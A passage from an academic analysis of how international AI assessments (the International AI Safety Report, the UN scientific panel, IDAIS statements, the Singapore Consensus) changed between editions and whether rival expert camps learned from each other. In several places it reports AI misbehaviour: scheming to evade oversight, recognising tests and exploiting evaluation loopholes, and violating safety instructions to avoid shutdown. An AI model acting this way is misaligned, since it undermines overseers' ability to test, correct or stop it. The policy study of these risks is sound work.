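Outside review has widened over time. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) said he had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted only a few civil society organisations. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts before the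 panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society read a combined draft. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes its drafts, review comments and replies, but the report's written rules do not require this. Without these documents, an outsider usually cannot trace a changed sentence to the comment that caused it.

### Disagreement on the record

The interim report said that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. They hoped the project would bring them closer to consensus. Eight months later the first full report repeated the statement almost word for word. The number of contributors had grown from 75 to 96, so the repetition does not show whether the original 75 agreed more than before.

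In 2026 Bengio and colleagues left the sentence out of the introductory page, where it had stood in 2025. They also softened the disclaimer that the report does "not represent" the views of the chair or any individual contributor, which had appeared in the first two editions, to "not necessarily represent". The contributors may have come to agree more, but the difference could also be due to the largely new writing team or to the smaller number of contested subjects covered.

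The interim report printed a dissent from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the report's tone was excessively negative and might lead policymakers to believe that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The first complaint resembles sceptics' criticism of the catastrophic-risk camp, and the second is closer to the concerns of the AI ethics camp.

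Some passages in the 2025 report look like replies to Seoighe. Bengio's team wrote that most of the time AI helps people to be more effective, warned that uncertainty can "evoke fatalism", and cited the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. However, the interim report had already stated that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, so Seoighe's influence is hard to establish. He remained Ireland's nominee, and the contents page of the 2025 report lists no annex of differing views. He may have been satisfied, or may not have used the option again.

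It is also unclear whose views a panel member expresses. Seoighe told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he had worked as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. Someone in that role may pass on objections he does not share, so even a signed dissent is weak evidence of his own beliefs.

### Three subjects compared

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
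| Loss of control | Implausible to some experts, likely to others, and "low-likelihood" but severe to a third group | The same three groups, with "modest-likelihood" for the third | Models more often recognise tests, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities |
| Biological misuse | No clear evidence that AI helps malicious people more than the internet does | A new model's plans often better than those of experts with doctorates | Several companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out real help to novices |
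| Open models | A passage within a section on general risk factors | A separate section among the risks, and a claimed consensus on marginal risk | A separate section under risk management |

### Loss of control

The change from "low" to "modest" concerns only the middle group of experts. Neither edition's summary gives the number of experts in each group. The wording may have changed because some experts raised their estimates, because the writers consulted different people, or because an editor thought "low" understated the middle group's view.

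Between the two editions, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. An outside research organisation found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. Researchers had also seen AI systems make modest progress in using computers autonomously and gaining unauthorised access to digital systems. Even so, Bengio's team reported that experts agreed, much as they had in May, that existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of this kind.

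The 2025 report also separates two questions that the interim report had mostly treated together: whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, and whether they would use that ability. On the first question, the report cannot rule out sufficient capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but considers them unlikely in that time if progress is slower. A sceptic and a worried researcher can both accept this statement while disagreeing about the pace of progress. The statement therefore identifies that pace as a crux (a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute).

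The objections also became sharper. Some mathematical models suggest that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to resist human control, because people might interfere with the goal. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. The interim report cautioned that most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, although developers can influence which goals a system acquires. The 2025 report went further, stating that some key models "wrongly assume" that all ways of generalising from training are equally likely. It added that researchers do not understand well what it means for current systems to have goals at all, and that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

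Between May 2024 and January 2025 the text therefore moved slightly towards the worried camp's view on likelihood and gave more space to the sceptics' objections. We would expect these changes if the two sides had come to understand each other better without agreeing. But a careful writer could also have made them alone, by reading what both sides had published.

New evidence is a simpler explanation for the change in 2026. The 2025 report discussed the possibility that a system might behave well only while people were watching, but treated it as a mostly theoretical question that evidence had not yet done much to clarify. A year later Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Researchers can study this behaviour by experiment, and the natural-systems hypothesis predicts that opponents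 will learn most easily on questions of this kind. But if the experiments changed anyone's mind, they could have done so without any discussion in the forum.

### Biological misuse

New evidence changed the text on biological weapons more clearly than on any other subject. In May 2024 the few existing studies had mixed results, and Bengio's team concluded that AI systems for biology did not "present a clear current threat". The release of o1 in September changed that assessment. Evaluators judged o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats better than those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about releasing a biological weapon rose from 15% for GPT-4o, released in May, to 80% for o1.

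The International AI Safety Report 2025 still expressed several important doubts. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, the people such assistance might make newly dangerous. The model sometimes left out safety information, such as a warning that an experiment would produce an explosive substance. Nobody had published a test of whether novices could carry out the laboratory work with a model's help, and building a weapon still required materials, expertise and manual skill.

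Much of this evidence came from o1's developer, OpenAI, which raised its own assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Bengio's team listed the lack of transparency and consistency in safety evaluations among the main gaps in the evidence. These results changed the report, but the change does not show that both camps had accepted them, as the data hypothesis would require.

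The standard of proof also changed. The 2024 edition looked for clear evidence that AI gave malicious people an advantage over the internet, and found none. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. An inconclusive test would have been reassuring by the first standard but a reason for caution by the second. The second standard may be the companies' rather than the report's, since the 2026 edition was describing their decisions. Still, a reader comparing the two editions cannot easily tell how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from a more cautious question.

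### Open models and marginal risk

The treatment of open models is the best candidate for an example of learning between camps. The interim report covered the subject in one long passage. It noted that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, but also that more people can then find and fix its faults. It said that the risk of deliberate misuse depends on a model's "marginal risk" compared with closed models and other technologies such as internet search, and it declined to assess the overall effect of open models.

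The first full report has a separate section on the subject. Bengio's team also wrote that since the interim report a "high-level consensus" had emerged that people should judge the risks of greater openness by marginal risk. They defined this as the extent to which releasing a model raises or lowers a given risk, relative to existing alternatives. The simplest version is:

M = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the probability of a particular harm if a developer releases a model's weights, and p₀ is the probability if it does not. M is negative if release helps defenders more than attackers.

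Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would succeed 5% of the time with existing tools and 6% of the time once a new open model is available. The marginal risk is one percentage point. A supporter of open models can argue that the research they make possible outweighs this small increase. A worried expert can reply that companies may later strengthen the safeguards on their closed models, which would lower p₀, while nobody can recall the released weights. She might add that if five successive releases each raise the probability by one point, it will reach 10%, although no single release looked dangerous. Both experts accept the formula but disagree about what to put into it and how to use it.

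Genuine agreement on marginal risk could therefore leave the dispute over release unchanged. It might still be valuable, because marginal risk could serve as the agreed measure that the data hypothesis requires. A sceptic who argued in early 2024 that open models added little to what people could find online would have had to reconsider when evaluators reported that o1 gave details they could not find there. o1 was a closed model, but an open model with the same abilities would have a higher marginal risk than earlier open models.

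The claimed consensus is weaker evidence that the forum caused any learning. The idea is older than the forum. It goes back at least to a Princeton workshop in September 2023, two months before Bletchley, in which Kapoor took part. It also appeared in the interim report, before the consensus is supposed to have emerged. Bengio's team did not specify who shared the consensus, so it may describe researchers in general and not the report's contributors.

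The people involved had also changed. Kapoor was not among the 16 writers of the interim report but joined for the first full one. Meta, which releases open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, were reviewers for the first time in 2025. We would expect marginal risk to have a larger role if these newcomers argued for a view they already held. That would not be cross-coalition learning unless they also changed a rival's mind.

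Some worried experts may have had little to learn, because research on biological misuse already used much the same comparison. That research uses the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do with existing resources such as the internet. In its discussion of biology, the 2025 report explicitly mentions marginal risk and notes that it is hard to measure without standard tests. The wider use of the term "marginal risk" shows that the two groups of researchers had come to share a vocabulary. They may also have discovered that they were asking the same question, which would be a useful result for a forum even if neither side changed its answer.

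In 2026 Bengio and colleagues moved the section on open models from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks. The move suggests that they were focusing more on how to handle such models in practice and less on openness as a danger in itself, though they may only have been tidying the chapters.

### People who stayed and people who left

All 16 people who wrote the interim report also worked on the first full report, and 13 others joined them. Most of these 29 left before the 2026 report. Of the 33 writers listed below the chair in 2026, 20 had not written for the previous edition and only four had written for the interim report. The two leaders of the earlier teams became advisers to the chair while the 2026 report was being planned.

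The senior advisers changed much less. Of the 24 in 2026, 16 had advised on all three editions, including Russell, Narayanan, Nelson and Vidushi Marda, who works on AI and human rights. Hinton joined for the first full report. Sabatier and Weible recommend this kind of continuity for building trust, but the advisers comment on the text rather than draft it. They may hardly have discussed each other's comments, since the written rules provide for meetings of the panel but not of the advisers.

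Some contributors' public statements give little sign that they changed their basic views. Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay on AI as a normal technology in April 2025, after the first full report had appeared with both their names in it. Their work on the report clearly did not lead them to put loss of control at the centre of policy, but it could have changed narrower beliefs, such as how useful they think evaluations of new models are. For Hinton, Russell, Nelson and Marda, the lists of contributors show only that they took part.

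The clearest change of mind on record is Bengio's own, and it concerns a narrow factual belief. In December 2024, after the writers had finished, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. In a note added before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". However, a test result changed his mind rather than an argument from a rival, and it probably made him more confident that AI was advancing fast.

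### The narrower scope of the second report

In 2026 the report stopped covering bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright. These subjects had taken up 29 of the 96 pages on risks in the first full report, nearly three times as many as loss of control. Market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research also no longer had their own sections. Bengio explained that after extensive consultation his team had narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It was meant to complement other assessments, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

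The narrower scope is defensible, since a report that covers everything takes longer to write, and speed matters more in AI than in climate science. In the Bletchley declaration, governments had also singled out frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues still covered some present harms, including scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, unreliable systems and effects on jobs.

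Research on the dropped subjects had continued to produce new findings, however. In 2025 Bengio's team had described recent studies in which language models responded differently to people who wrote in African American English. Someone in the AI ethics camp could fairly ask why this was less urgent than a risk that had not yet materialised. That question concerns policy core beliefs. The change of scope settled it for the report, in a way closer to the catastrophic-risk camp's priorities, without anyone having to be persuaded.

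The change also makes the editions harder to compare. If worried experts had learned about discrimination from Nelson or Marda, it would most likely have shown in the sections on bias, which no longer exist. The 2026 contributors may also appear to agree more because they had fewer subjects to disagree about. If each camp ends up working mainly on its own international assessment, experts will have fewer chances to answer their rivals, however good either forum is.

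### The United States

The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 report, and the published lists of advisory panel members are consistent with this. The 2025 list included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 list has no American nominee, although it includes all 29 other countries from the 2025 list.

It is unclear what a government refuses when it declines to back such a report, because the 2024 rules contain no stage at which governments sign or approve the text, and every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent their views. We can therefore infer little from the refusal about whether the experts agreed. American scientists, including researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, continued to write the report. Khan had joined the panel under President Biden, so the refusal may reflect the later change of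 government rather than anything officials had learned about AI.

The refusal is evidence about the forum's prestige, on which the forum hypothesis depends. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, apparently judged that it could stay away from the forum. Scientists weigh this choice differently from governments, because they may care more about their standing among colleagues than about who endorses the result. But if officials in Washington no longer take the report seriously, an American expert who disagrees with its approach has less reason to spend months arguing with the people who write it.

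## The United Nations advisory body and scientific panel on AI

Bengio's team expected their narrower 2026 safety report to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. The panel's 40 members include specialists in human rights, child safety and labour as well as in AI security and control. Writing their first report together gave members of rival camps a good opportunity to learn from each other, but they divided the writing by subject, so they could agree on a text without persuading each other.

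### The advisory body

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked in 2023 and 2024 and published *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended creating the panel. When the panel first met in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the advisers' work as policy-oriented and the panel's as scientific (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). He also praised the advisers for producing clear recommendations despite their different perspectives.

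Such a recommendation is weak evidence of learning, because rivals could support it for different reasons. An adviser who feared loss of control might have wanted early warning of dangerous systems, while a colleague from the AI ethics camp might have wanted evidence that did not come from the companies.

### Forty experts and two co-chairs

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. Each year they must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. Their mandate excludes military AI, which removes one likely source of disagreement. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and two are from the United States.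 *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, lists researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the nominees.

The panel fits the definition of a professionalized forum fairly well, because appointment by the General Assembly carries prestige and the members' task is to assess evidence. But the members trained in different fields. They include physicists, doctors, lawyers, economists, a philosopher and a journalist. Their independence was also disputed from the start. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies must balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility, and lose authority if they fail.

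The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Their public concerns differ. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. Ressa warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Her statement is about the people and companies in charge of AI, which is closer to the views of the AI ethics camp.

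When Ressa and Bengio presented the report on 1 July 2026, each also raised the other's subject. In the United Nations transcript of the briefing, Ressa names uncertain human control over AI as one of three headline findings, and Bengio warns about disinformation and concentrated power. This could be a sign of cross-coalition learning, but it could also reflect their role as co-chairs, who have to present the whole report. Bengio's earlier safety reports had also already covered disinformation and market concentration. When they spoke for themselves, Ressa said that poisoned information kept her up at night, while Bengio focused on AI systems that design their own successors.

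Ressa also said she had "learned a ton" from the work. Her example was the supply chain for AI chips, in which single companies dominate crucial steps. She clearly learned something, but it supports her existing criticism of powerful technology companies, so it may have reinforced her beliefs.

### How the panel wrote its report

Bengio described the process to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The panel formed a working group for each of the seven themes it chose: AI science; uses in fields such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. Members ranked the groups and joined those where they thought their expertise would be most useful.

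This arrangement makes good use of expertise but tends to separate the camps. A scholar of children's rights will probably choose the group on child safety, and a researcher who studies deceptive AI will probably choose the one on security. Each then works mostly with people who already think the subject is important.

The panel took sensible precautions against this. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole panel met weekly, and at least one volunteer from each group joined an editorial team that handled urgent decisions. Members also spent three days together in Madrid in April. In all, they held more than 60 virtual meetings in about three months, whereas Sabatier and Weible recommend about six over a year. Ressa said they wrote the report itself in about a month and a half. A member with two or three meetings a week had little time left to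 question another group's draft.

Ressa told the General Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the negotiations, and that putting brilliant people together "makes disagreement more precise". We would expect this if members came to understand each other better without agreeing. She also said that a panel of 40 builds "toward the center", and that its findings were therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This resembles the restraint of the IPCC's authors, and it makes the panel's text a poor guide to what any one member believes.

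### Four subjects in the preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its first publication a preliminary report. The report covers the main concerns of all three camps, but describes disagreement about some of them in much more detail than about others.

| Subject | A main finding | Disagreement or uncertainty on record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The risk grows significantly as AI agents gain autonomy, and reliable methods of control are lacking | Little; the panel mentions what "some forecasters" expect but no opposing view |
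| Human rights | AI extends surveillance, can discriminate, and makes some decisions hard to challenge | Experts dispute whether AI interfered in particular elections |
| Child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes | AI may also help children to learn and express themselves, under suitable safeguards |
| Labour | Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI saw relative employment fall by about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect | Forecasts differ by an order of magnitude, and the panel draws no clear conclusion |

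Surprisingly, the UN panel left out the experts who find loss of control implausible, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Bengio's safety reports of 2024 and 2025 had included them. The panel also listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, among them jobs, the environment and biological misuse, but not loss of control. These were only examples, so the omission may mean little. In its opening summary on AI science, the panel wrote that the field is advancing "ultimately" towards self-improving systems. At the launch, Bengio was more cautious, calling rapid self-improvement one plausible scenario and mentioning researchers who think progress has reached a plateau.

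One possible explanation is that sceptical members found the recent evidence convincing, including the experiments cited by the panel in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Another is that the panel had few sceptics, or that they left the subject to the security group. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", but under its disclaimer it represents only a broad consensus and no member is expected to endorse every point, which would have made it easy for sceptics to leave the subject to others. The report includes no individual dissents.

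The panel's agreement with the safety report is not independent confirmation either, because Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also repeatedly cites Bengio and colleagues, including in its discussion of alignment (whether AI behaves according to human goals and values).

### Where the subjects meet

The panel did connect the camps' concerns in some places. It describes bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control together as risks of misaligned AI. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. The panel discusses it both as an alignment failure that attackers could exploit and as a danger to vulnerable users, including a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. An alignment researcher could explain to a child-safety expert how training rewards flattery, and could learn from that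 expert how a lonely teenager responds to it.

The panel also discusses the benefits and risks of open models together. It explains that countries can adapt an open model to local languages and keep sensitive data at home, and that no company can revoke their access. It also warns that users can remove safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. An expert from either camp could learn from this comparison. But although the panel cites a paper on open models by Kapoor and others for a different point, it does not use the term "marginal risk", on which Bengio's team had reported a consensus in 2025. If that consensus was as broad as Bengio's team suggested, we might expect the idea to appear in a report that he co-chaired.

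Elsewhere the panel presents contrasting passages without relating them to each other. The first chapter contrasts AI with electricity, which took decades to reach most households, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The panel therefore calls AI the first technology to "compress adoption from decades into months". In the second chapter, the panel treats electricity as a parallel. Factories had electric power for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they first had to reorganise around electric motors, and the panel expects AI to need similar changes. Just before this passage, the panel defines adoption in a box as the integration of AI into workflows and production, which is much slower than signing up for a chatbot.

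Both comparisons can be correct, since individuals may try a tool quickly while organisations take years to use it well. But if the panel had brought the passages together, it could have asked whether slow adoption also gives people more time to keep AI agents under control, a question on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the worried camp. Instead, it left readers to find the material for each side in different chapters.

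The economics chapter contains an even clearer example. The panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters predicted economic growth under several scenarios for AI progress. Their disagreement has two parts:

V = W + B

In a footnote, the panel reports that the vast majority of the variance in the forecasts comes from differences among people forecasting for the same scenario, rather than from differences between the scenarios' average forecasts. Experts who agreed on how fast AI will advance would therefore still have most of their current disagreements, mainly about how labour markets will absorb it. The pace of progress may be a crux in disagreements about loss of control, but it doesn't seem to be one for economic growth.

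At the launch, however, Bengio was asked about economists and said that they typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". That is nearly the opposite of the footnote. He was answering without notes and may have had other economists in mind, but his answer suggests that a member can put his name to another group's finding without changing his own view.

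Haste may explain some of this. The executive summary counts new jobs from 1945, while the economics chapter counts them from 1940, and the governance chapter's cross-reference on evaluation is to the wrong section. With a few more months, the panel might have caught these errors and also compared the arguments.

### Why members can agree without learning

The camps disagree more about whether discrimination or loss of control deserves more attention than about whether either is a real problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one member would spend 80% of a research budget on loss of control and 20% on human rights, while another would do the reverse. Both can sign a report with a chapter on each problem. The first loses nothing by accepting the chapter on rights, especially if the second accepts the chapter on control in return. A year later, each may still want the same split.

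If the report had to recommend a single budget, at least one side would have to give way. The two sides might bargain their way to a 50:50 split, so a joint budget would not prove learning either. But each side would probably have to explain to the other why its own problem was more serious.

Groups that draft side by side do not need to have that conversation. In the chapter on human rights and democracy, the panel calls the move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required". In the section on AI agents, it describes them as a step change that requires action. The panel does not say which is more urgent, so each group can regard its own subject as the priority.

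The ban on recommendations has a similar effect. Bengio defended it at the launch by distinguishing truth from preferences. He said that mixing the two distorts the truth, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He has a good point, since members who had to negotiate policy might start to judge findings by the policies those findings supported. But preferences account for much of the division between the camps, and the panel leaves them out. Its members may learn facts from each other's fields, which would count as learning under the advocacy coalition framework if it led them to revise a secondary belief, though the report gives them no occasion to defend their priorities.

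The panel could keep its scientific mandate and still test members' beliefs more directly. For example, it could ask the security and human rights groups to write one chapter on whether independent access to AI models reduces both kinds of harm, and to list the evidence that would change each group's view.

### Geneva and after

Governments received the report just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN had created the dialogue to discuss policy so that the panel could concentrate on evidence. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, according to the UN. According to Mila, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, quotes Bengio as saying that concentrated commercial and geopolitical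 interests largely dictate the direction of AI.

The broker hypothesis would require the report to have changed some officials' minds, and a shared starting point for discussion does not show that it did. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June, states asked many questions about the AI divide, concentrated power and national sovereignty. Officials who arrived with these concerns could find support for them in the report without learning anything from its passages on loss of control.

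Trust in the panel may also depend on who funds it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic body, as donors. Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed. Even if these ties did not influence what the panel wrote, people who distrust those companies could cite the ties to dismiss findings they dislike.

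The panel plans short thematic briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. Specialists will probably write most of these, which would continue the division of labour. The panel's first full annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Members serve for three years, so the report should have largely the same writers as the preliminary one. Comparing the two would then avoid the main difficulty with the safety report, where most of the writers changed between editions.

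## Joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore Consensus

In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a few dozen scientists and policy experts sign one short statement, so each has to accept all of it, whereas members of the UN panel could leave most subjects to the colleagues who wrote about them. The computer scientists Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series in 2023. Yao and Zhang are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. By April 2026 participants had met five times and issued a statement each time. Getting Chinese and Western experts to agree in public is an achievement, but several of the leading signatories had already said that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

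### Five meetings and their statements

The main organiser is the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. Participants discuss technical and political questions, write a joint statement and usually present it to people in power. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives in Beijing, and policymakers in Venice.

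The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The 19 signatories published their statement on 31 October, just before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley, gives the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories thought AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They asked governments to register the most capable models, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They wanted "clear red lines", with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed one, but did not specify the lines.

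Participants specified five in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
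- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024 focused on enforcement. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed international agreements on emergencies, funds for research on verifying safety claims, and a requirement that developers submit a safety case before deploying a model above certain thresholds. A safety case is an argument, here a quantitative one, meant to convince outside experts that a system is safe.

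The Venice participants also trusted testing less. In Beijing they had listed "rigorous empirical evaluations" among the ways a developer could show that its system would not cross a red line. Six months later they wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. Their proposal for safety spending also became vaguer, changing from one third of research budgets to "a significant fraction" of global spending.

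The July 2025 statement from Shanghai differed from earlier ones mainly in its evidence. Its 32 signatories said that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that earlier statements had placed most risks in the future, though it found much of the rest familiar. Concordia AI has a stake in the statement, since its chief executive signed it.

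The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to malicious use of AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) includes the full English text of the statement. Participants forecast that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They wanted legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, which they thought especially important for open-weight models. They also asked developers to restrict access to dangerous capabilities and to filter hazardous biology out of training data. The statement mentions loss of control only at the end, among future risks.

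The London text does not mention red lines, although the participants described systems that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system. They may have thought that no system had crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which requires an autonomous attack and serious losses. They may also have concluded that governments were more likely to delay a release than to order a shutdown. That conclusion would be a change in a secondary belief about policy instruments, but the published texts do not show whether the participants reached it.

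### Which divide the dialogues cross

Organisers and journalists usually present the dialogues as a bridge between China and the West. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema, called the Venice statement the most substantive consensus so far. Noema is published by the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The Ditchley signatories had already used the phrase in the article's title, calling AI safety "a global public good".

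Some participants had taken similar positions before they first attended. In May 2023 Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, had already co-authored Bengio's paper on managing extreme AI risks when they joined the dialogues in Beijing. The paper appeared online in October 2023 and in the journal *Science* the following May. Gao Qiqi of Fudan University was also a co-author before he first signed a statement, in Shanghai. Yao was another co-author, but the paper appeared online in the same month as the Ditchley meeting, so it is not evidence of what he thought beforehand.

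These people did not have to change a policy core belief to sign a statement about catastrophic risk. The signatory lists from 2023 to 2025 also contain few obvious opponents. Bender, Nelson, Marda, Narayanan and Kapoor are all absent. Under the three-camp division, the dialogues therefore took place mostly within the catastrophic-risk camp, and according to the framework, allies should learn from each other fairly easily.

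The result is much the same if we divide people by their views on China, as Sinkkonen and Haar did. A Western scientist who attends a dialogue in Beijing or Shanghai probably favours engagement with China already. A signature from an American official who wanted to cut China off from advanced chips would be better evidence of learning between coalitions.

Contact between countries may still have reduced the devil shift. An American who assumed that Chinese researchers cared only about winning a race could discover in Beijing that some of them also feared losing control of AI. That would improve the American's understanding of a rival country, which could matter a great deal in a crisis, but neither the American nor the researchers would have to revise a belief about AI.

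Participants from companies are the most likely to have learned something, because they had more reason than a professor to resist audits and mandatory spending. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Private answers from them before and after the meetings would be better evidence of learning than another statement from the founders.

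### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus involved more people than the dialogues and committed them to less. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and government safety institutes. A planning committee of eight, six of whom had signed at least one dialogue statement, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. The participants then commented on the draft over several rounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after deployment.

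The Singapore Consensus excluded policy and highlighted "areas of mutual interest", where developers could share findings without losing much to competitors, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aircraft safety. This is a sensible basis for cooperation, but it makes agreement weak evidence that rival coalitions have learned from each other. A sceptic who thinks loss of control very unlikely can still support research on measuring the risk, and may expect the research to prove her right.

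The group met again in May 2026 and in July published a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It moves societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, from a subsection to a fourth main area. It also sets priorities for preventing sexualised deepfakes and for stopping chatbots from reinforcing users' harmful beliefs. Bengio's safety report had dropped several present harms from its scope that same year.

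The AI ethics camp might have influenced this change. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, contributed to both editions. But the 2026 contributors gave a different reason, that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They listed priorities for seven policy areas, none of which is discrimination, labour exploitation or concentrated power. They did write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives and accountability. People in the AI ethics camp have long made that argument. The earlier edition contained a milder version of it, that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

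### A paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, 22 researchers and AI company staff, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that this might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

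Their argument is more explicit than anything in the dialogue statements. Better AI systems act as additional researchers, who build better systems, which add still more researchers. But good ideas also become harder to find. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects in a simple model of full automation:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

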